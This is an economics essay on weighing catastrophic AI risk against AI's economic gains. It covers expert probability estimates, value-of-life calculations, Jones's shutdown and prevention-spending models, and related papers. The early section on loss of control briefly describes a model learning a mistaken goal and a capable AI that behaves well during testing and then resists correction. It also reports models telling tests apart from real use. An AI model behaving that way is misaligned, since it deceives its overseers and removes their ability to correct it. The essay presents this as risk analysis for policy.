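# Reducing catastrophic AI risk without disrupting the economy or innovation: what safety measures cost and what they buy

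## What is being traded against what

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills very many people or permanently ends human control. Existential risk is the part that involves human extinction or an equally final loss. Proposals to reduce these risks range from making companies publish their safety plans, which costs little, to a worldwide stop on the development of more capable models, which would interrupt hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. Every such proposal trades some money, time or medical progress for a reduction in risk that nobody can observe directly. Economists have standard tools for such comparisons, but they developed them for car crashes and air pollution. Part of the dispute over AI policy is whether these tools work for an accident that could happen only once.

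### How likely a catastrophe is

One of the two main routes to disaster is misuse, where people use AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review produced with help from over 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

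The other route, loss of control, needs no malicious person. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the outputs they like, and the system may learn a goal that only resembles the one they intended. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the model ran to the right anyway. A mistake like that is harmless while people can switch the system off. A far more capable system with a mistaken goal would have reason to behave well during testing and to resist correction once it could. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would leave people less time to notice the mistake.

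Researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has said 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he thought the chance of human extinction within the next decade was more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many readers took this for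 marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a planned sale of shares. Hinton, who has no such shares to sell, gives a similar figure.

These numbers are hard to compare because Hubinger's has a deadline and concerns extinction, while Amodei's has no deadline and covers a bad outcome that he left vague. Surveys at least ask many people the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about extinction or something similarly bad, using four different wordings. The median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have shifted a good deal with small changes of wording, so the consistency here is reassuring, though it shows only that the opinion is stable and not that it is correct.

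### How large the gains may be

Forecasts of AI's economic benefits vary about as widely. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. For instance, if tasks worth 5 percent of output became 13 percent cheaper, the economy would gain about 0.65 percent. Using published estimates instead of these round numbers, the paper calculates a gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

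In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use companies' spending to infer how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify the investment, assuming the companies do not expect to lose money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026.

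The calculation is short. AI equipment wears out at about 25 percent a year, so yearly spending of $155 billion would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the firms will have spent about $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, they want *m* times the old stock. They must also replace what wears out, which is a quarter of the old stock in the first year and a quarter of the new one in each of the three years after that:

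2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*

This gives *m* ≈ 2.7. Since AI made up only about 3 percent of the economy beforehand, multiplying its output by 2.7 adds 5.4 percent to GDP by 2030. Bigger gains need further jumps of the same size, and Wachter and Wachter allow for one in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a probability of one half. GDP gains 19.7 percent if one happens and 58.2 percent if both do.

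Only the lowest of these figures is derived from the spending data, and it relies on 2027 totals for which no company has issued formal guidance. The two 50-50 odds are assumed because the true probabilities are unknown. Wachter and Wachter also concede that the firms may be overbuilding, as telecommunications companies did with fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, or that each may be investing as though it will win a market they cannot all win.

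These percentages measure GDP and Acemoglu's 0.66 measures productivity, so comparing them directly makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the president's economists, his estimate appears as 0.9 to 1.6 percent of GDP, at the bottom of a table whose top entry reaches 45 percent. The economists are too quick to suggest that AI investment in early 2025 already seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. Spending on a data center counts toward GDP whether or not the data center ever pays for itself, and Acemoglu's estimate concerns what happens after that spending.

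Nearly all the forecasts in that table assume that AI replaces human labor only in part, while Hubinger and Hinton are worried about systems well beyond that. A fair comparison uses the risks and gains of equally capable AI. Weighing a 10 percent chance of extinction against a 0.7 percent gain in productivity fails this test, because AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also produce gains far larger than Acemoglu's forecast. So does weighing the largest growth forecast against the dangers of today's chatbots.

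### Four kinds of cost, and who bears them

Compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff, tests, audits, paperwork and delays to meet a rule. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most did so voluntarily, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law. Once the law requires these documents, paying the engineers and lawyers who produce them becomes a compliance cost. The developer pays first and may later pass the cost on to its customers. The burden is heaviest for small firms, because a safety test costs about the same regardless of the firm's size.

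When a safety rule delays a technology, people lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, including lives saved. If a rule delays a cancer drug produced by AI research from 2035 to 2037, patients whom the drug could have saved will die in between, and neither they nor their families will know that the rule played a part. Shulman and Thornley count missed cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation. The harm falls mostly on old and sick people, many of them in countries that had no say in the rule.

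An abrupt change of course would also do damage beyond delaying benefits. By March 2026, Microsoft had disclosed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some starting as late as its 2031 financial year. If a government stopped development of the models these buildings are meant to serve, Microsoft would still owe the rent. Shareholders and lenders would lose first, then construction workers and suppliers. Because American growth now relies on AI investment, many people outside the industry would lose next.

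A temporary restriction could also become permanent. For example, a two-year limit on the size of models might lapse only once a regulator certifies larger ones as safe. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The certificate might therefore never come, and the people harmed by that would mostly be young or not yet born. Someone who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to kill everyone will answer that the limit should stay until somebody has demonstrated safety. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

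### Putting a price on a risk

To compare such costs with a fall in risk, economists begin with expected value. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Wachter and Wachter's three outcomes are GDP gains of 5.4, 19.7 and 58.2 percent, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, so the expected gain is about 26 percent.

The calculation also needs a dollar value for deaths. The value of a statistical life is the amount a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. American agencies derive it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an added one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year for $1,000, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and uses $14.2 million for 2025. Writers on AI risk usually round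 to $10 million.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person who faces it. Jones (2025) uses the same example in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and notes that $100,000 is more than a year's economic output per person.

Analysts also discount future benefits, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, because money could earn a return in the meantime and people prefer to have good things sooner. American agencies have used rates between 2 and 7 percent. A benefit of $100,000 ten years from now counts as about $74,000 today at 3 percent and $51,000 at 7 percent. If the benefit is fifty years away, the figures are $23,000 and $3,400. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a measure against a distant danger is worth its cost, though it matters less for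 someone who shares Hubinger's ten-year horizon.

Analysts can also turn the question round and ask how much a measure would have to achieve in order to be worth its cost. This is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the expense:

break-even risk reduction = cost / (population × value of a statistical life)

Valuing the lives of 330 million people in the United States at $10 million each gives a total of $3.3 quadrillion. A measure that costs $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of everyone's death by 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 33,000. A $1 trillion measure breaks even at 0.03 points. If the catastrophe would kill only half the population, the required reduction doubles, and discounting over ten years at 7 percent roughly doubles it again.

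This method is useful because people who disagree about a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even point. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies it to the danger that scientific progress will make biological disasters more likely. By its calculation, the net benefits of science fall to zero if such disasters add 0.16 percent a year to the death rate. Forecasters with strong track records expected about 1/77 of that increase, and specialists in the field expected about a quarter of it. Science remained worth pursuing under both forecasts, despite the large gap between them.

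### Where these sums mislead

The formula is harder to apply to AI policy because it requires the change in risk that a particular measure would bring about, and all the estimates quoted above concern the total risk. Even if the total risk were 10 percent, a rule might not reduce it, and could raise it if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. Almost nobody has published figures for these changes, and the break-even values are so small that intuition is no help in telling a reduction of 0.003 points from one of 0.0003. Even for the total risk, Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A supporter and an opponent of the same measure can therefore each pick a number that supports their position and that no evidence contradicts.

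The dollar value placed on a life is also less reliable than it looks. It is estimated from small risks to individual workers, but people's willingness to pay does not rise in proportion to the danger. Someone without $10 million could not pay that much even to escape certain death. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, shows how much this can affect a conclusion. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had analyzed that danger using a value of life that varied with the probability of losing it. The article rejects this adjustment, applies a standard $5 million to every person on Earth, and finds that the case for building accelerators then looks very weak.

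Expected value also treats a 1 percent chance that all 330 million Americans die as equal to the certain death of 3.3 million, which troubles many people. Averaging makes sense for an insurer, whose good and bad years even out. But there are no later years after an extinction, and the sum above does not count the generations who would have lived in them. Loss of control could be just as final. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, writes in a summary of the 2026 safety report that regaining control might be "expensive or even impossible", whereas a government that holds back a model for a year and finds it harmless can release it the year after. So there is reason for somewhat more caution than expected value alone would support, though less where delay also does irreversible harm, as it does to patients who die while they wait.

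## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth? Charles Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes everyone richer each year it runs but might also kill everyone in any of those years. He then works out when a society that weighs all its members equally should switch it off. His analysis starts from the technology, whereas a break-even calculation starts from the cost of a safety measure. A journal published the paper in 2024, and most later economic work on the question takes it as a starting point.

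### A rule for switching AI off

In the simple version of the model, society decides only how many years, *T*, to run the AI. Consumption, the dollar value of what a person uses up in a year, starts at *c*₀ and grows at rate *g* while the AI runs. It ends at *c* = *c*₀ × exp(*gT*), where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Each year the AI runs, there is a probability *d* that everyone dies, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is exp(−*dT*). If people survive, their consumption stays at *c* for ever.

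Let *u*(*c*) stand for utility, the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Society picks the *T* that makes this product as large as possible:

exp(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*)

Population size and the discount rate only multiply the whole expression by a constant, so they have no effect on the best *T*.

Now consider one more year of AI. With probability *d* people lose everything, an expected loss of *d* × *u*(*c*). If they survive, their consumption rises by *g* × *c* dollars. Writing *u*′(*c*) for the well-being that one extra dollar brings, the gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). Society should carry on while the gain exceeds the loss and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

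*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates its present level from the value of a statistical life. If that is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. Average American consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose.

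For his main example, Jones sets *g* at 10 percent, five times the rate at which American incomes have grown over the past 150 years, and *d* at 1 percent. He calls his values for *d* "completely made up". With these numbers *g*/*d* is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. If *d* is 2 percent, *g*/*d* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

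### Why curvature matters so much

The time it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 only a quarter as much. Setting today's consumption to 1 and the starting value of life to 6 gives these results:

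| Curvature | Utility | Value of a year of life | Consumption when it reaches 10 | Years of AI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 + ln *c* | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In the log case, ln *c* has to rise by 4, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of survival is then exp(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. (For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.) At a curvature of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer.

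The reason is that at a curvature of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would improve a year of life by only one sixth, so even a society that could have it tomorrow should reject any chance of extinction above one in seven. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result "unappealing", and it helps explain why most economists assume a curvature above 1.

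The ceiling on utility is an assumption, because economists estimate curvature from choices people make within the ordinary range of incomes, and we can learn little from them about life at 55 times today's consumption. The ceiling might also rise, since AI that speeds up research would presumably create new goods, as earlier research created antibiotics, which even a rich man in 1700 could not buy. Someone who finds this convincing should accept more risk than the second row of the table allows, though hardly as much as the first.

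### What longer lives do to the answer

Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or does without it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent and 1 percent of people die each year. The largest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

where welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's future utility. At a curvature of 2, an AI that raises growth to 10 percent justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. One that delivers infinite consumption at once justifies only 7.1 percent, because of the ceiling.

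The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also improves medicine. Halving the death rate to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent, or from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at a curvature of 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so a life today is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. With the lower death rate, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is equivalent to a certain 50, so the medical gain alone offsets a one-in-four chance of extinction.

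Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction falls between the two cutoffs for a curvature of 2. On these numbers, faster growth alone would not justify that risk, but doubling the human lifespan would.

That conclusion depends on what medicine could achieve without the dangerous systems. Jones cites protein folding and drug discovery as early signs of AI's medical value, and such narrow tools can be built without a model capable of taking control of anything. Suppose these tools alone would lower the death rate to 0.75 percent. The risky AI would then contribute only the rest of the improvement, and the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would fall from 29 percent to about 18 percent.

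Giving the distant future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings no medical gains and raises it if AI does. Without those gains, the acceptable risk shrinks toward zero as the discount rate does, since extinction would destroy an almost endless future. With them, Jones finds that it can exceed 90 percent, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a permanently larger population. In a simpler example, a world lasting 10,000 years has a million births a year, and halving the death rate raises its population from 100 million to 200 million. The acceptable risk there is close to one half, but only someone who thinks that doubling the number of people alive doubles the value of the future should accept that risk.

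### Growth without AI, and the option of waiting

In the simple model, an economy that switches AI off stops growing altogether. This makes the AI look better than it should. If incomes would rise by 2 percent a year anyway, AI contributes 8 points of growth and not 10, and extinction destroys a future that was going to be richer than the present. With log utility and a 2 percent discount rate, the stopping rule becomes

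6 + ln *c* + 0.02/0.02 = 0.08/0.01

so ln *c* only has to reach 1, and the 40 years shrink to 10. At a curvature of 2 or 3, society never switches the AI on. The second version of the model already includes ordinary growth, and it still allows a 4.9 percent risk because a single gamble there buys fast growth for ever.

Jones also leaves out the option of delaying AI, though he mentions that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. His numbers can still be used to estimate how large a reduction in risk would justify a delay. With a one-time risk of 4 percent, growth of 10 percent with AI, and a curvature of 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about 0.12 percentage points, to 3.88 percent. With log utility, which gives more weight to the postponed gains in income, the year has to reduce the risk by 0.66 points. If AI would also halve the death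 rate, the required reduction at a curvature of 2 is 0.58 points, so longer lives are a reason to move faster as well as to accept more risk.

A pause of this sort seems to do little harm if it postpones only growth, but it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. If the developers spend the year idle and restart with the same methods, the risk is still 4 percent and society has lost a year of benefits.

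### Whether speed itself adds to the danger

Jones assumes that a society without AI faces no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject that assumption, since nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses already exist. They separate state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. State risk builds up over time. If the world has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, spending 50 years there brings a total risk of about 5 percent, and spending 25 years brings half that. A society that stays at this stage forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe.

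Wealth also helps, because people give up consumption for safety more readily as they get richer. Jones's society stops early at high curvature for the same reason. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has done in some countries, and faster growth makes the safe period come sooner. The effect can be small. In one worked example, a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

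In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Several conditions have to hold for faster growth to reduce risk:

- Existing technology must already be dangerous, or standing still would be safe.
- The danger must eventually fall toward zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed.
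- Protective technologies must speed up along with the dangerous ones.
- Safety policy must tighten as society gets richer. If it improves on a fixed timetable, faster technology can outrun it and turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe.
- Running many risky experiments at once must not be much more dangerous than running them one after another. 2PM's *Strategy*, a business commentary, quotes a passage from the 2025 text in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that otherwise faster growth increases transition risk. They add that the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as any state risk exists.

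A race to build more capable AI doesn't fit these conditions well. It speeds up one technology rather than all of them, and legislators and safety researchers need calendar time to catch up. The risk from standing still also builds up very slowly. At a background risk of 0.01 percent a year, a century without progress carries about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and the chance takes almost 7,000 years to reach one half. Anyone who believes that the next few AI models carry a 10 percent risk could therefore defend a long pause even with state risk included. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

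The distinction exposes a weakness in simple calls to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies it to a single AI developer and points out that slower progress spreads the same dangerous steps over more months without making them safer. It also gives the models already in use longer to cause harm. Delay therefore helps only through the safety research that people do in the meantime.

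Gan's scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of losing control at full speed, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path. By then it has more chips, so development takes a smaller share of them and leaves more for safety. The risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. This result depends on an assumed productivity of safety research. Nobody has measured the real figure, and if it is much lower, the same delay reduces the risk by much less.

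### Disasters that arrive later

In both of Jones's versions, people learn immediately whether they have survived. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) adds slower disasters that follow once AI has taken over the main decisions in an economy. An AI's goals might cover only part of what people need, and it might stop providing something vital, such as fresh water, once technology lets the AI do without it. It might start with good goals that nobody can correct when circumstances change. Or the side effects of very fast growth might build up until they kill everyone.

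Their main case assumes a utility curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent with AI against 1.75 percent without. Under these assumptions, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. It should accept certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger keeps rising with consumption, society should never build the AI. With log utility, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45 percent, and society would accept certain extinction after only 42 years. These results are a good reason to distrust log utility, or a 3 percent discount rate, for decisions of this kind.

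Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent is far below Jones's 4.9 percent for the same immediate gamble, although their lower curvature and faster growth should make it larger. It is lower because their model values life much more highly. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their published figures fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, utility is so near its ceiling that extra consumption adds almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure is 6, based on the pay people accept for dangerous work. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's main case, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent therefore results mostly from how they scale consumption, and a government should not quote it as a safety standard.

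Their reply to Jones on medicine also fails to address his argument. They argue that misaligned AI is far more dangerous than the background risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and wars that AI might reduce. But Jones's calculation rests on ordinary deaths from illness and old age, which kill about 1 percent of people every year in his model, thousands of times the natural risk of extinction. Their discussion of delayed disasters is more useful, because a society that has come through the first few years of advanced AI might wrongly conclude that the danger has passed.

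### One planner for everyone

Each of these calculations assumes a single decision-maker acting for all of humanity, and Jones acknowledges that he sets aside how anyone could achieve a shutdown. Rivalry changes the result even if neither side wants to dominate the other. Suppose two equal countries each run their own AI, each gains 10 percent growth from it, and each causes half of the 1 percent yearly risk. A country deciding alone compares its whole gain with only the half of the risk that it controls, so its *g*/*d* is 20 instead of 10. At a curvature of 2, both countries then run AI for 11 years instead of the four and a half they would choose jointly, and the chance of extinction rises from 4 percent to about 10. Both would be better off with an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. Gan includes rivalry only as a deadline, assuming that the leading country can delay for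 about a year before a competitor catches up.

Using a planner also hides disagreements between rich and poor. Jones notes that people with little money should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone with half the average American consumption would want to run the AI for more than 11 years, while someone with twice the average would never start it. But this result assumes that the poorer person's own consumption grows by 10 percent a year. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies and the poorer person's consumption grows by only 2 percent a year, that person should refuse too. A gamble can therefore look attractive for a society based on average growth even when few of its members would choose it for themselves.

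These models also don't require anyone to agree to the risk. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company executives will decide, and they suspect that such people fear catastrophe unusually little. Competition may also push them to go ahead against their own judgment. With most economic policies, the winners can compensate the losers afterwards, which makes it easier to defend a decision that some people opposed. No one can be compensated after extinction, so a net benefit is a weaker justification for taking this risk than for a trade agreement or a new airport.

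## How much should a country spend on prevention?

A government that will not switch AI off can still pay to make it safer. In a second paper, published in 2025, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens and asks how much of its income a country should spend to lower the risk of extinction. He first thought the question was too open-ended for economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic gave him a way to approach it.

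### The Covid-19 comparison

Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans. Jones estimates that the mortality risk was roughly 0.3 percent and that the lost economic activity was nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many researchers think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk from AI could be worthwhile.

The pandemic shows that a rich country will give up a lot of income when enough people fear for their lives, but it is a poor guide to how much a country should give up. Jones concedes there is little sense that 4 percent was optimal, and his earlier model with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. On the other hand, many people later decided that some closures, especially of schools, had lasted too long. The cost should also be compared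 with the deaths that the precautions prevented, whereas the 0.3 percent roughly measures the deaths that happened despite them.

AI also differs from the COVID-19 pandemic in ways that matter for politics. In 2020 people could see the hospitals filling up, and they knew that keeping apart would slow the virus. Much of the lost output came from people staying at home to protect themselves. Individuals can't protect themselves from a misaligned model that way, so the government would have to pay for prevention with taxes, even though many voters doubt the danger and researchers are still looking for a remedy.

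### How the model works

A country has income *y*, spends *x* on prevention and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Let *δ*(*x*) be the probability of extinction after spending *x*, *V* the well-being people can expect from the rest of their lives, and *β* a discount for the wait. The country chooses *x* to maximize

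*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

It should keep spending until one more dollar does as much good in prevention as in consumption:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the well-being people lose by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar on prevention, multiplied by the value of the lives it protects.

Each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove part of the risk, and that every additional year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of whatever remains of the rest. In his main case the risk starts at 1 percent, money can remove half of it, and one year's GDP removes half of that half. If *n* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, then

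risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

Jones says in slides on the paper that spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it only to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending would get it below 0.5 percent.

The table gives his main results. The last three rows apply his condition for spending nothing, which holds when the danger is small or when spending does little to reduce it.

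| Scenario | Initial risk | Share that money can remove | Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1% | 50% | 50% | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Half the risk | 0.5% | 50% | 50% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk | 2% | 50% | 50% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Less of the risk is removable | 1% | 20% | 50% | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Spending is less effective | 1% | 50% | 20% | 7.2 | 0.93% |
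| Spending is more effective | 1% | 50% | 80% | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts | 1% | 50% | 50% | 29.5 | 0.56% |
| Very small risk | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Almost none of it is removable | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| Spending hardly works | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0 | 1% |

The percentages are high because an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption in the model, so even rather ineffective prevention can appear worth the money. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and the other assumptions as widely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

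These estimates leave out people not yet born. When Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present population, average optimal spending rises to 18.4 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending is zero falls to 15 percent.

### Ten years of spending, counted as one

These results fail a simple check. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk in the main case is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet the best policy in the table costs 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 158 percent of one year's GDP, and removes only two thirds of that risk. Per person, the policy costs about $134,000 and reduces risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

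The trouble seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of spending as one year's cost. With the units matched, the best level of spending is zero in every row of the table except the one that includes a future generation, where it is about 5 percent of GDP. It would also fall to zero in most of the simulations that leave out future people.

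Jones's argument still holds for people who think the risk is larger. Once the units match, his percentages apply to risks ten times as high, so a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10 percent, should therefore favor spending on the scale Jones describes. Under the main case's other assumptions, spending 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile for purely selfish reasons only if the risk is above roughly 2.6 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, the case for spending that much depends on the benefit to future generations, or on prevention working better than Jones assumes.

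### Nobody knows what a dollar buys

The assumption about how well prevention works is the weakest part of the analysis. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at a conference in July 2025. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) calls the paper "admirably bold" but puts two question marks over the step where Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent. In the pandemic, the deaths had a clear cause and the costs were well defined, whereas with AI it is not even clear what the investment would consist of.

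Another of Lashkari's comparisons is climate change, a threat with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, on which the United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP. By that standard, 1 percent of GDP for AI would not be unusually large, though its benefits would be harder to estimate than the carbon saved by a wind farm. He also asks about catastrophes that leave people alive, such as an extreme concentration of power, which a method based on the value of lives saved will miss.

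Some economists handle unknown probabilities by choosing the action that does best under the worst plausible assumptions, an approach Lashkari raises as a possibility. This rule doesn't necessarily justify more spending, because the worst plausible assumption may be that the risk is high and spending does nothing to reduce it. In that case, a government following the rule would spend nothing.

Jones's assumption may also understate what the first dollars achieve. If spending a whole year's GDP, some $31 trillion, removes only a quarter of the risk, then a research program of a few billion dollars achieves practically nothing, and few people who work on AI safety would accept that. Early spending in a small field can go to the most promising ideas. If risk falls steeply with early spending and then levels off, that would support a large increase from today's level, but not spending 16 percent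 of GDP.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley assume far more effective spending. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that costs up to $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of dying then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, even if only Americans already alive are counted, because they receive about 80 percent of the benefit.

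Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions are that spending $400 billion would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, that a life is worth $11.8 million and that the discount rate is 3 percent. Under these assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. In Jones's main case, the same spending would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. Some of that gap arises because Shulman and Thornley cover three dangers, but most of it comes from disagreement about how much spending can reduce the risk.

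They defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is a reasonable guess, but they have better evidence for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, so spending $32 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. No such record exists for AI. Pandemic defenses take up most of the package, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of it. The benefits of that $10 billion match its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by about one in 330,000, before discounting. That spending is therefore much easier to defend than 1 percent of GDP every year.

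### Why not spend more for the sake of the future?

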